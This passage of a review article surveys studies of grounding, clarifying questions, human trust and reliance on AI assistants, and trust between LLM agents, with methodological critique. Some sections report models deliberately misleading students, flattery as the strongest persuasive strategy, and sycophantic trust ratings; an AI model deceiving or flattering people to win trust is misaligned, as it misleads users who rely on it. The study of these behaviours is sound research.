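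Extra turns did make all the models worse at two games in which one player describes a picture and the other picks it from a set, mainly because the models stopped too soon. When choosing among six photographs, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average, so it usually answered after the players had exchanged fewer than 50 words, even though its instructions were to ask for more information rather than risk a wrong guess. A tester could accept answers only on the last turn to find out whether the unused turns would have helped.

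Scores rose substantially with more turns in only one game, in which each player has a list of people and the two have to find the one person on both lists. But the models mostly named one person after another until they hit the right one. With a list of nine people, one guess finds the match in 1 game out of 9, and seven different guesses find it in 7 out of 9. With 16 turns, a program that proposed people at random beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning. Every game of this kind needs a random-guessing baseline, because more turns can also allow more guesses.

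In the chess game, two players each see one position from the same match and have to work out which came first. They can usually tell by comparing piece counts, and a player can send its count in one message. Pairs that do this gain little from further conversation, so a score that doesn't improve with more turns is weak evidence that a model converses badly.

Newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends with a fixed budget. When each turn had the same token limit, Gemini 3.5 Flash got better at chess with more turns, but the extra turns also gave it more tokens in total.

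Eisenstein and colleagues looked for a cause in how the models talk. Giving in to the partner too easily doesn't seem to be the main problem. When one Gemini 2.5 Pro player accepted the other's early suggestion about the chess positions, the suggestion was right 95% of the time. The models' messages also contained a higher proportion of informative words than people's. In an earlier version of the photograph game, people succeeded 86% to 91% of the time with about 60 words between them. The comparison with the models is loose because these people spoke aloud, had no word limit and chose from a larger set of pictures.

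### When words cost little

GPT-5's long, unchanging descriptions may be a sensible strategy. People save effort by shortening theirs, but Jones and colleagues point out that a model has no built-in reason to be brief. A detailed description that worked last time will probably work again, and a shorter one might not. In their game, pairs of GPT-5 models shortened their messages only from 58 words to 56, but their accuracy rose from 56% to 99%, higher than that of human pairs. They must therefore have learned something from playing together.

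Whether this strategy is better depends on the price of a word. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each word costs *c* points, so that the average score for a description is

accuracy − *c* × words.

With a penalty of *c* per word, GPT-5 pairs scored 0.99 − 56*c* by the end and human pairs scored 0.93 − 6*c*. The human approach is better whenever *c* is above 0.0012, which means the penalty for 830 words outweighs one correct answer. Wang and colleagues deliberately didn't penalize words, to match the instructions given to people. They accept that this may explain GPT-5's long messages, but argue that it doesn't explain why real partners had no more in common than strangers. That argument is weakened because their measure had little room to show a difference.

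Models can shorten their descriptions when told to. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) repeated the basket game over five rounds with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. When the prompt only encouraged cooperation, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 averaged 710. An explicit instruction to shorten cut this by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's descriptions of the baskets fell from 59 words in the first round to 33 in the last, overlap reached 1.00, and accuracy was 97.5%.

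These are the signs of a conceptual pact, but a model that shortens names because it was told to may not be responding to its partner at all. It would be more informative to tell the model that it loses points for each word and let it work out that shorter names would help.

When the partner is a person, long descriptions take effort to read, and they also worked less well. In Jones and colleagues' game, pairs of one student and one GPT-5 model reached only about 70% accuracy. GPT-5 tended to describe shapes and angles, whereas people compared the figures to familiar things.

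In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use such comparisons and to shorten its descriptions over the game. Its messages became as short as people's and accuracy improved, but mixed pairs still did worse than human pairs, so message length can't be the whole problem. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well together. Jones and colleagues suspect that partners need similar ways of seeing the figures before they can agree on names. If so, success would be a property of the pair rather than of the model, which a tester who pairs a model only with itself could easily miss.

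### Training models to use shorter names

Models can also learn to shorten their descriptions without being told to. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Gemma 3 12B on simulated games. For each picture, the speaker model wrote four descriptions, and a listener model guessed from each one. The training favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess over any that were longer or led to a wrong guess.

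The trained models then described new pictures to people. Over a game with photographs, messages became 41% shorter and success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the end of a game, listeners responded faster to these models than to versions trained only to be understood, which supports the idea that long descriptions take people more time.

The training had to reward both success and brevity. When it rewarded only success, messages grew 7% longer over the course of a game with photographs. Rewarding only brevity made them so uninformative that a GPT-5-mini listener did little better than guessing.

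The games had only four pictures, and the listener could respond only by clicking on one. They show that a model can produce shorter names that people understand, but not that it can adopt a name someone else proposes. It is also unclear how much the model was responding to its listener, since it could have learned to drop words each time a picture came up, whether or not the last description had worked. Jones and colleagues checked for this in their own game by comparing what directors did after correct and incorrect guesses. People reused more of their wording after a correct guess, and so did GPT-5 when its partner was another GPT-5. With a human partner, GPT-5 showed no significant difference until it received the instructions to behave more like a person.

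Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained models on television scripts, in which characters often mention something in full and later refer to it more briefly. They tested the models on a game without pictures, where the speaker must describe an everyday object without naming it. Messages became up to 26% shorter over six repetitions, and the listener, GPT-4o-mini, got better at identifying the object. The training didn't include this game, so the models seem to have learned a fairly general habit of shortening repeated references.

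Hua and colleagues also had 200 people play as speakers, but left 35.5% of them out of the comparison because they kept changing their wording. Some apparently thought the rules required this. Vaduguru and colleagues likewise found that some human speakers kept giving long and varied descriptions. Leaving such people out shows clearly how partners settle on names, but exaggerates how reliably people do so. To judge whether a model is unusual, a tester should compare it with everyone who understood the rules, including those who never shortened their descriptions.

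## Measuring understanding and trust in conversations with people

In the picture-matching task, a card in the wrong place shows that the partners misunderstood each other. When someone asks an assistant for help with a cover letter, there is no correct answer to check against, and often only that person knows what they meant. A tester can still study their messages, ask the person how the conversation went, and record what the person does with the advice. These measures can give different results, so it matters which one a study reports.

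### Coding a log for grounding acts

Coding a log means labelling each message by what it does in the conversation. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) sorts grounding acts into three groups. Advancing acts signal that the speaker has understood, disambiguating acts lower the risk of a misunderstanding, and addressing acts respond to one that has already happened. The examples below apply this scheme to the conversation about the train.

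| Group | Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advancing | Next turn | The assistant gives the departure time she asked for |
| Advancing | Acknowledgement | "I see, you want the late one" |
| Advancing | Follow-up | "Would you like a return ticket too?" |
| Disambiguating | Clarification | "Do you mean the 18:40 or the 21:10?" |
| Disambiguating | Over-response | She asks for one time and gets the whole timetable |
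| Addressing | Repair | "No, I meant Friday" |
| Addressing | Reformulation | She asks the same thing again in other words |
| Addressing | Restart | She opens a new chat within 30 minutes and tries again |

Shaikh and colleagues coded three sets of conversations. WildChat (55,344 conversations) comes from people who shared their chats with OpenAI models in return for free access. Bing Chat (13,100) comes from a commercial assistant also built on OpenAI models. In MultiWOZ (490), a person played the assistant, which provides a rough human baseline.

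GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels. To check them, three of the researchers labelled 108 messages by hand. At first they often disagreed about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up, and settled these cases by discussion. Compared with their final labels, the model scored 0.75 on average on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels. It scored 0.67 on clarifications, but the sample contained only seven of them.

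When an act is rare, even a few labelling errors can badly distort its measured frequency. If the labeller mistakes one in 50 ordinary replies for a request for clarification, a model that never asks for clarification will appear to do so in 2% of its replies. A tester measuring a rare act should therefore check by hand a few hundred messages that received the label and a few hundred that didn't.

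### Who does the work of grounding

People made a repair or reformulation in about 23% of their messages to a model, compared with 7% when a person played the assistant. The 23% doesn't count restarts, which are also a sign of trouble. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions were restarts, and a tester who reads each conversation separately would miss them.

The models asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, while their users did so in 6%. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that models are three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but this compares assistants with users. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, so the difference doesn't show that a person in the model's place would have asked more.

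The contrast is clearer for follow-ups, which users asked 15.6 times as often as the models did but only 1.7 times as often as the human assistants. The models also over-responded in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for human assistants. Over-responding may partly make up for asking fewer questions, because an assistant that lists both late trains lets the user choose without an extra turn. The tasks differed between the logs, which Shaikh and colleagues say makes direct comparisons difficult.

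There is no correct rate of clarification. A rise could mean that an assistant has become more careful or that its users have become harder to understand. One solution is to track how conversational acts such as clarification change as partners repeat a task. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) does this with a puzzle to see whether pairs need to repair fewer misunderstandings over time. It uses GPT-5.2 to label the messages.

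Another approach is to compare the acts with the outcome. *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) studied 200 text chats in which one person helped another fix a computer running Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. Annotators marked "friction", where the conversation stalled because the partners wrongly assumed they shared some piece of knowledge. Friction occurred in 53% of the chats that solved the problem and 64% of the rest, a gap that could be due to chance with so few chats. Requests to clear up a misunderstanding went unanswered in 11 of 36 cases when the pair made no progress, and in 17 of 75 when it made some.

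Friction is hard to label. Two annotators' agreement was only 44 to 66 out of 100, even when any overlap between the passages they marked counted as a match. GPT-4o found the obvious cases but missed subtler ones. In one chat, the helper wrote "try" before a command, and the other person typed "try" as part of the command. GPT-4o didn't recognise this as the cause of the confusion.

### Trouble that follows trouble

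Early grounding failures predict later ones. In WildChat, the chance of an addressing act was 12% in the first turn, but 30% in the second turn if the first had contained one. In Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as a compounding effect, which suggests that one failure helps cause the next.

Differences between conversations could produce the same pattern, as with the humanlike behaviours that Ibrahim and colleagues counted. If 20% of requests had a 40% chance of trouble in each turn and the rest had a 5% chance, trouble would occur in 12% of turns overall and in about 28% of turns that followed trouble. These figures are close to WildChat's, even though no failure in the example causes another.

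To find out whether failures cause more failures, a tester could give the same request to many people, have the assistant misunderstand half of them on purpose in the first turn, and compare the number of repairs in each half from the third turn onwards. Even without a causal link, an early repair is a useful warning that a conversation may need help.

### A benchmark for asking at the right time

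Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark, Rifts, to test whether models ask questions when they should. They trained a small Llama model to predict from a user's message which kind of grounding act the user's next message would contain. The model doesn't see the assistant's reply in between, which makes this difficult. It scored 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Rifts contains 1,740 WildChat prompts for which the forecast was confident and correct. If the user went on to repair or clarify something, the model should ask for clarification, as with the prompt "I need to remove a heart". If the user went on to ask for more, the model should ask a follow-up question. Otherwise, it should answer.

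The seven models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, averaged 23%. They answered directly in 96% of the cases where that was appropriate, but asked the right kind of question in only about 2% of the others. Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% when the forecaster decided whether to instruct it to ask. The table compares these results with two strategies that ignore the prompt. The strategies' scores are calculated from the number of test prompts of each kind.

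| Strategy | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of the seven models | 23% |
| Never ask anything | 24% |
| Always ask for clarification | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the forecaster | 54% |

An assistant that answered every request with a clarifying question would score about twice as high as the best of the seven models, even though it would frustrate people. Evaluations should therefore report the overall score with separate scores for prompts that call for a question and prompts that don't.

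The answer key is also debatable. Someone who asks what causes tailbone pain and then asks another question may be curious rather than misunderstood. The key also depends on how people responded to the older models behind WildChat. All seven tested models date from 2024 or early 2025, and *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants now ask clarifying questions more often, so the 2% is probably out of date.

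Rifts grades a single reply, so it can't measure how a question affects the rest of the conversation. Measuring that requires people who answer the question and then decide what to do with the result.

### Feeling understood, trusting and relying

If the user with the train ticket says that the assistant knew exactly which train she meant, she is reporting that she felt understood. If she rates its trustworthiness 6 out of 7, that is stated trust. If she lets it buy the ticket without checking, that is reliance. Whether her reliance is appropriate depends on whether the assistant picked the right train at the right price, which she may not know.

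Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. In the pilot study for *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants followed a chatbot's advice on cybersecurity settings, and some carried out instructions that they said they distrusted. Detecting this mismatch requires both a questionnaire about participants' trust and a record of their clicks.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that try to measure whether reliance is appropriate. In the simplest approach, reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. The table gives made-up numbers for someone who receives 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are correct.

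| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (80) | 72, appropriate | 8, under-reliance |
| Wrong advice (20) | 6, over-reliance | 14, appropriate |

This person handles 86 of the 100 cases appropriately and accepts 78 pieces of advice. Someone who accepted 78 at random would handle only about 67 cases appropriately, so the acceptance rate alone shows little. The share of appropriate decisions can also mislead, because someone who accepted all the advice would handle 80 cases appropriately without judging any of it.

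A useful measure is the acceptance rate for right advice minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice, which here is 90% − 30% = 60 percentage points. The difference is zero for someone who accepts everything or accepts at random.

People may also agree with correct advice simply because they already knew the answer. In 20 of the 22 studies, people therefore answered first, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. The informative cases are those where the person's first answer differs from the assistant's and one of them is right. In these cases, the tester counts how often people drop a wrong answer for correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer despite wrong advice.

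This method suits a single recommendation better than a conversation. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that chatbot users rephrase their questions, refine the results and combine parts of several replies, so there may be no single moment when they accept the advice. The advice can also change during the conversation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants' final answers agreed with it in nine of them. A tester therefore has to record which of the assistant's answers a person finally used and whether it was right.

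### What clarifying questions change

Zheng and colleagues measured all four quantities in one experiment. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each decision came with three requirements. The assistant first asked half the participants two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received a recommendation of about 200 words for each decision, which the researchers had assembled from paragraphs prepared in advance. One of each participant's three recommendations met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one.

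In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be working within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that met this preference but would take two weeks to arrive.

People who had answered questions felt better understood (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9) and were more satisfied. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81, and felt less need to double-check it. They also accepted more recommendations unchanged, whether right or wrong.

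| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without questions | 61% | 39% | 22 points |
| After questions | 76% | 52% | 24 points |

The difference in acceptance rates between right and wrong answers hardly changed, so the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer, not worse at telling right from wrong. Whether that is harmful depends on how often the assistant is wrong. In the experiment, two-thirds of the answers were wrong, and the share of appropriate decisions fell from 61% to 57%. If 90% of answers were right and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment, the share would instead rise from 61% to 73%. The questions would then do more harm than good only if accepting a wrong answer were at least ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which is plausible for medical advice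 but not for advice about earbuds.

These calculations count every rejected right answer as a mistake, which Zheng and colleagues deliberately avoid doing. When the assistant didn't ask questions, it chose among the preference options at random, so people sometimes had a good reason to ask for something else. Requests based on preference fell from 19% of cases to 11% when it did ask. Part of the increase in acceptance came from better answers, but that doesn't justify accepting a lock that arrives a week late.

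People were more likely to miss errors in the parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of answers with an error there and 43% with an error elsewhere. The exchange may have made the matter feel settled, as acceptance does in Clark and Brennan's account of grounding, or a paragraph tailored to a person's choice may look more convincing. To separate these explanations, a tester could include the preferences in the opening request for one group and have the assistant ask about them for the other, then give both groups identical answers.

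Stated trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups on any of three questions. But when asked directly, 81% of the people who had answered clarifying questions agreed at least somewhat that being asked them made them trust the final response more. They may have trusted that response more without changing their view of the assistant, or the wording may have led them to agree. Whether the study found a large effect on trust or none therefore depended on which type of question it used.

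### Reliance over several conversations

Zheng and colleagues asked about trust once, at the end. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how reliance changes by having students discuss five questions of science, logic or probability with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. For each question, the students chose one of two answers, talked to the model for up to five minutes and chose again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to make things up.

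In the third experiment, 420 students got advice from either the model or a one-line hint. The advice was right in all of the first four rounds or wrong in all of them. In the fifth and last round, it always contradicted a correct answer that the student was very sure of. Some students learned the correct answer after each round and others didn't. The table shows how often students who talked to the model gave up their correct answer in the last round.

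| First four conversations | Learned the correct answers | Didn't learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Model always right | 67% | 38% |
| Model always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who found out the correct answers relied much less on a model that had misled them. Without that feedback, the model's record made no significant difference to how much students relied on it. Many real conversations are like the second case, because people often ask about things they can't check, or only find out years later whether the advice was good.

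The 67% counts as over-reliance by the definition above because the model was wrong, but it is reasonable to trust an adviser who has been right four times out of four. Testers should therefore distinguish misjudging a single answer from having a poor policy for when to trust the model across many answers.

In the first experiment, students came to rely more on an always-right model and less on an always-wrong one. When the always-right model disagreed with a student, it persuaded the student over 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. For the always-wrong model, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. These rates combine the effect of a model's record with the effect of its current answer being right or wrong. The last conversation gives a better comparison, since models with either record could then be arguing for a right or a wrong answer.

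The students' ratings of the models also did not match their behavior. In the second experiment, where nobody received feedback, they rated the always-wrong model as making errors more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 out of 7), but they accepted its last answer about as often (89% of the time compared with 90%). They may have had doubts that were too weak to make them reject the answer.

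The third experiment also shows why studies of conversations need a control. Students who talked to the model gave up their correct answer 42% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw only the one-line hint from an "LLM Assistant". The 25-point difference measures the effect of the conversation beyond that of the hint.

### Trust before and after an error

Measuring how an error affects trust requires ratings from before the error, after it and after any attempt to repair trust. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, came close to this with 120 people and a friendly chatbot called Drew. Drew made small talk, stated a common health myth (for example, that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron) and chatted some more. Then a web page, an expert chatbot or Drew itself corrected the claim.

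All three corrections reduced belief in the myth about equally. At the end, people who had heard the correction from Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups. Sen and Lee conclude that Drew preserved its credibility by correcting itself. But they measured belief before and after the correction, and trust only at the end, so they cannot tell whether any of the corrections repaired trust. It could have fallen in all three groups, or risen above its starting point in one.

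Research on robots gives a better model for the timing, although its numbers may not carry over to chat. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 30 people rated their trust in a construction robot at nine points, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one task, the average was 65.3 before they met the robot, 76.5 after it succeeded, 57.0 after it failed and 65.6 after it apologised with a sad face. The share of lost trust that returned was

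(65.6 − 57.0) ÷ (76.5 − 57.0) = 44%.

Trust had recovered completely when compared with the first rating instead of the second. Studies that report recovery should therefore state which rating they use as the baseline.

Trust can also partly return without any attempt to repair it. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), after a robot broke people's trust, their average trust rating climbed back to 7.89 in a group that heard an explanation and partly recovered, to 6.21, in a group that didn't. Without the second group, the explanation would have seemed to cause the whole recovery.

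### How asking about trust can change it

Repeated ratings show when trust changes, and an assistant might be able to use them. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users reported their trust after each interaction and the assistant adapted its behaviour in response, which reduced under-reliance when trust was low and over-reliance when it was high. However, asking people about their trust also gives them a reason to think about it.

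The wording of questions about trust can make people suspicious. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) includes a questionnaire, for use after each task, that asks people how far they agree that the system is deceptive and that they are wary of it. Someone who had never considered deception may start looking for it in the next task. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people about false answers they had received from chatbots, and one participant remarked, "Damn, now I have even less trust." Being asked could also raise later trust ratings, if someone who has just given a high rating wants to stay consistent with it.

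A tester can measure how questions about trust affect the result by asking half the participants during the conversation and the other half only at the end. If the two groups give different final ratings, or check the assistant's answers at different rates, the earlier questions have changed the result. The tester can also ask each person only once, at a randomly chosen point, and combine the answers to show how trust changes over the conversation. This takes more participants, but no one's answer is affected by an earlier question.

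Behaviour can be measured without repeatedly interrupting people. Zheng and colleagues, for example, studied engagement by recording reading times and how often people opened the sources. But a short reading time is ambiguous, since the person may trust the answer or already know the subject well. Asking people for their own answer before they see the advice is also an intervention, because it makes them think about a problem they might otherwise have left to the assistant.

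### Why high trust can be a bad result

A high trust rating is desirable only if the assistant is trustworthy, and an assistant can gain trust in ways unrelated to accuracy. Of the persuasive strategies that Jones and colleagues examined, flattery had the strongest link with success. Training an assistant to raise its trust ratings could therefore make it flatter people without making it more accurate.

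A single rating also hides how a person's trust varies by topic. One participant in the study of false answers would never trust ChatGPT on important questions outside their own knowledge, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. This may be sensible, but an average rating would not accurately describe either attitude.

A more useful test compares versions of an assistant that differ in accuracy and checks whether people trust the more accurate ones more. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students learned the correct answers, and they rated the always-right model 4.1 out of 7 for reliability and the always-wrong one 2.5. In the second, students did not learn the correct answers, and the ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both models received higher ratings in the second experiment, but the ratings in the first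 better reflected the models' accuracy.

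## Measuring how far a model trusts its partner

Suppose the assistant buying the train ticket gets its prices from a second model, run by a ticket seller. A tester could ask the assistant how far it trusts the seller's model, see whether it pays the quoted price, or see whether it first checks the price on the rail company's site. Asking is easiest, but the assistant doesn't have to act on its answer. Paying puts money at stake, but the assistant might also pay because it is careless or generous. Checking the price takes effort, so an assistant that doesn't check is relying on the seller's word, unless it never checks anything.

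### Three turns of small talk

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) compared a questionnaire, investment games and a persuasion test on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Two copies of the same model talked to each other, and the researchers measured how far one copy (the trustor) trusted the other (the trustee).

The researchers first tried to build trust. In some versions, the trustee made small talk for three turns, following instructions such as to pay compliments or be funny. In others, the researchers pasted in a script in which the two were already gaming friends or podcast partners. They also wrote system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) that told the trustor about its relationship with the trustee. They used these prompts both with and without small talk, which made 24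 versions in all.

The questionnaire comes from research on couples and has 18 items about dependability, faith and predictability. One item is about whether the trustor feels secure because it knows the trustee will never let it down. After the trust-building, GPT-4o gave much higher ratings for faith, and Gemini for faith and predictability. DeepSeek's ratings hardly changed, and no model rated dependability significantly higher. Three turns of small talk are no evidence of future loyalty, so Buyl and colleagues suspect that the higher ratings reflect sycophancy.

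Some items are also confusing. One combines the statement that the trustee is "not very predictable" with the statement that people can always be certain how it will act. Agreeing with the second statement expresses trust, but the scoring counts any agreement as distrust.

The 36 investment prompts cover 12 games, each played with $10, $1,000 and $100,000. Only five games have the trustor hand over money in the hope of getting it back, as in the one-shot trust game. Two have the trustor give money away with no prospect of a return, which measures generosity. The rest are joint projects and other games in which both players choose at the same time.

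In the persuasion test, the trustor answered 434 contentious questions, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, and 1,225 about which of two political figures had done more good. A copy of the model then wrote an argument for the opposite answer. The trustor read the argument, responded to it and answered again. The researchers counted a changed answer as trust. They reused each question's argument in every version, so differences between versions can't come from better arguments.

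The table shows the average scores before any trust-building.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 47% | 47% | 54% |
| Investment games | 76% | 44% | 72% |
| Changed its answer to a contentious question | 36% | 78% | 60% |
| Changed its answer about political figures | 23% | 61% | 32% |

GPT-4o was the readiest to invest and the hardest to persuade, while Gemini was the reverse. How the models rank therefore depends on which measure is used.

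Trust-building raised the persuasion rates of all three models, but it raised investment mainly for Gemini and made DeepSeek invest significantly less when the stakes were high. GPT-4o and DeepSeek already scored over 70% in the investment games, which left them less room to rise.

Buyl and colleagues then ranked the 24 versions by how much they raised each score. Rankings from the same kind of measure, such as the two persuasion tests, agreed closely. Correlations between rankings from different kinds of measure ranged from weak to strongly negative. Small talk combined with a system prompt raised persuasion scores the most and investment scores the least.

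These correlations compare ways of building trust, so they don't show that a model that reports more trust will invest less. The 24 versions also fall into only four groups: small talk, scripts, system prompts, and system prompts with small talk. If system prompts raise persuasion and lower investment regardless of their wording, all ten versions that use one will follow the same pattern. The correlation would then mostly reflect a difference between a few groups rather than 24 separate results.

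### Whether persuasion measures trust or compliance

Four of the five system prompts encourage the trustor to welcome disagreement or learn from its partner, and one describes the trustor as "open to persuasion". A model that changes its answer under these prompts may simply be following instructions. The fifth prompt states only that the trustor is talking to another language model, and it had clearly less effect than the others.

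Small talk without a system prompt also raised persuasion rates, and it is a fairer test because it contains no such instruction. But friendly conversation could make a model more agreeable towards everyone. To check this, a tester could have a newcomer present the argument after the small talk. If the model gives way to the newcomer just as often, the small talk hasn't created trust in the partner. Replacing the small talk with an equally long but neutral conversation would show whether friendliness matters.

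Changing an answer about political figures also doesn't involve the risk that trust does. The change may be reasonable too, since a good argument should persuade a model no matter who makes it. Persuasion is therefore as ambiguous a measure of trust as it was of theory of mind. It is better evidence about the danger that a stranger can make a model easier to sway with a few friendly messages.

None of these versions gave the trustor any evidence that its partner was reliable. A test of whether a model trusts the right partners has to give each partner a track record.

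### Paying to check a teammate

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured trust by how rarely a model pays to check its teammates' work. Four players need a four-part password to escape a room. Each player can solve one arithmetic puzzle, which gives one part. For the other parts, players can see who supports an answer but not the answer itself. Three players are copies of the model being tested, and the fourth, D, is a program that gives right or wrong answers on a schedule.

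In each round, a player can do one of three things:

- **Pass.** The player does nothing.
- **Check.** The player pays one of its four coins to see another player's puzzle and solve it.
- **Volunteer.** The player submits a full password. If it is right, all surviving players escape with their remaining coins. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies.

If nobody volunteers, the game kills one player at random, so players can't keep checking safely.

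Some models check a lot regardless of who their teammates are. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that remembers nothing from earlier games. Both versions play by the same rules, but only the one with memory can learn who is reliable. Trust is measured by how much less the version with memory checks than the version without it. The table shows the average number of checks per game for the three copies together.

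| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When D was reliable, the first four models cut their checks by about 60% to 85%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. GPT-5.4-mini had a smaller drop, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it is statistically significant.

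### Learning about the partner or about the game

The number of checks includes checks of every teammate, not just D. Claude Opus 4.6 aimed 24% of its checks at D without memory and 12% with a reliable D. Its checks of D fell from about 1.2 to 0.2 per game, while its checks of the other players, all copies of itself, fell from 3.7 to 1.2. About 70% of the drop was therefore in checks of players other than D. GPT-5.1 rarely checked D even without memory, so almost all of its drop was in checks of the other players.

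The copies may have earned trust too, since they were presumably good at simple arithmetic. But memory also lets a model learn how to play. After several games, one Opus player noted that everyone was escaping in a single round. A model that has learned to volunteer early will check less, whatever it expects of its teammates. The version without memory can't learn about the game or its teammates, so comparing the two versions doesn't show which kind of learning reduced checking. A better control would let the model keep its memory but give it new teammates in every game. If checking fell just as far, the drop would come from learning the game.

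Chen argues that a model that was only saving money would cut its checks regardless of D's record. GPT-5.1 checked D about 0.56 times per game after D's single failure, compared with 0.06 when D was always right, while its checks of the others rose only from 0.36 to 0.62. This is the best evidence in the study that checking can measure trust in a particular partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also directed more of its checks at D after the failure, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same number of checks and aimed the same share of them at D whether or not D had failed.

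### How trust broke and recovered

To test how models respond to failure, Chen ran several series of 11 games each, in which D was wrong once, twice or three times. Players were never told that D was wrong and had to work it out, for example when a volunteer died or when someone's check produced a different answer.

A failure in the first game can only delay trust, because no trust has formed yet. The failures in games 4 and 5 are a better test of broken trust, because D had been right three times before. In that series, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game, compared with 1.3 when D never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.9 compared with 2.2. Models generally checked less as D answered correctly again, but by game 11 most still checked more than when D never failed.

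The paper also claims that two failures in a row damage trust more than two spread apart. The table shows the share of checks that the two Claude models aimed at D.

| When D was wrong | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 25% | 25% |
| Games 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% |
| Games 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% |
| Games 4 and 5 | 27% | 39% |

The models made almost the same total number of checks whether D failed in games 1 and 2 or in games 1 and 5, so the difference is in whom they checked. A model that only counted failures should be at least as suspicious of D after failures in games 1 and 5, because the second failure is more recent. Chen suggests that the written summary that models carry from game to game explains the result. A model may note that D is unreliable after two failures in a row but treat two isolated failures as slips. A tester could investigate this by reading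 the summaries, or by editing them and seeing whether the model's checks change.

However, Opus checked D fewer times after the adjacent failures in games 4 and 5 than after the spread-out failures. This contradicts the claim, unless the effect depends on failing at the very start.

Part of the difference also comes from which games count. The figures leave out games in which D was wrong. When D failed in games 1 and 2, all nine remaining games came after both failures. When it failed in games 1 and 5, three of the nine came after only one. If suspicion depended only on the number of failures so far, Opus's share in the spread series would be about

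(3 × 25% + 6 × 53%) ÷ 9 = 43%.

This explains more than half of the gap between 53% and the real figure of 37%. For Sonnet, the same calculation gives 46%, far above the real 24%, so something else must account for most of its gap.

The last three games avoid this problem because all the failures have happened by then. In those games, Opus aimed 55% of its checks at D after the early pair of failures but only 39% after the middle pair, perhaps because D's good start made the later failures matter less. GPT-5.1's share was higher after the middle pair (92%) than after the early pair (82%). The paper doesn't give these figures for the spread failures, which would be the most useful comparison.

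The samples are small. Each model played five series with a reliable D and ten with each pattern of failures. Games in the same series aren't independent, because one unlucky death can affect every later game, so the sample size is the number of series. A drop from 4.9 checks to 1.3 is probably too large to be due to chance. The effect of adjacent failures is much less certain, since it varies between two models and has no confidence interval.

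### What a check is worth

Low checking is a sign of trust, but whether it is wise depends on the price. Suppose a player has *K* coins, is sure of the other three parts of the password and thinks D is wrong with probability *p*. If it volunteers without checking, it keeps *K* coins with probability 1 − *p*, so it expects (1 − *p*)*K*. If it first pays *c* coins to check, it keeps *K* − *c*. Checking is worthwhile only if

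*p* > *c* / *K*.

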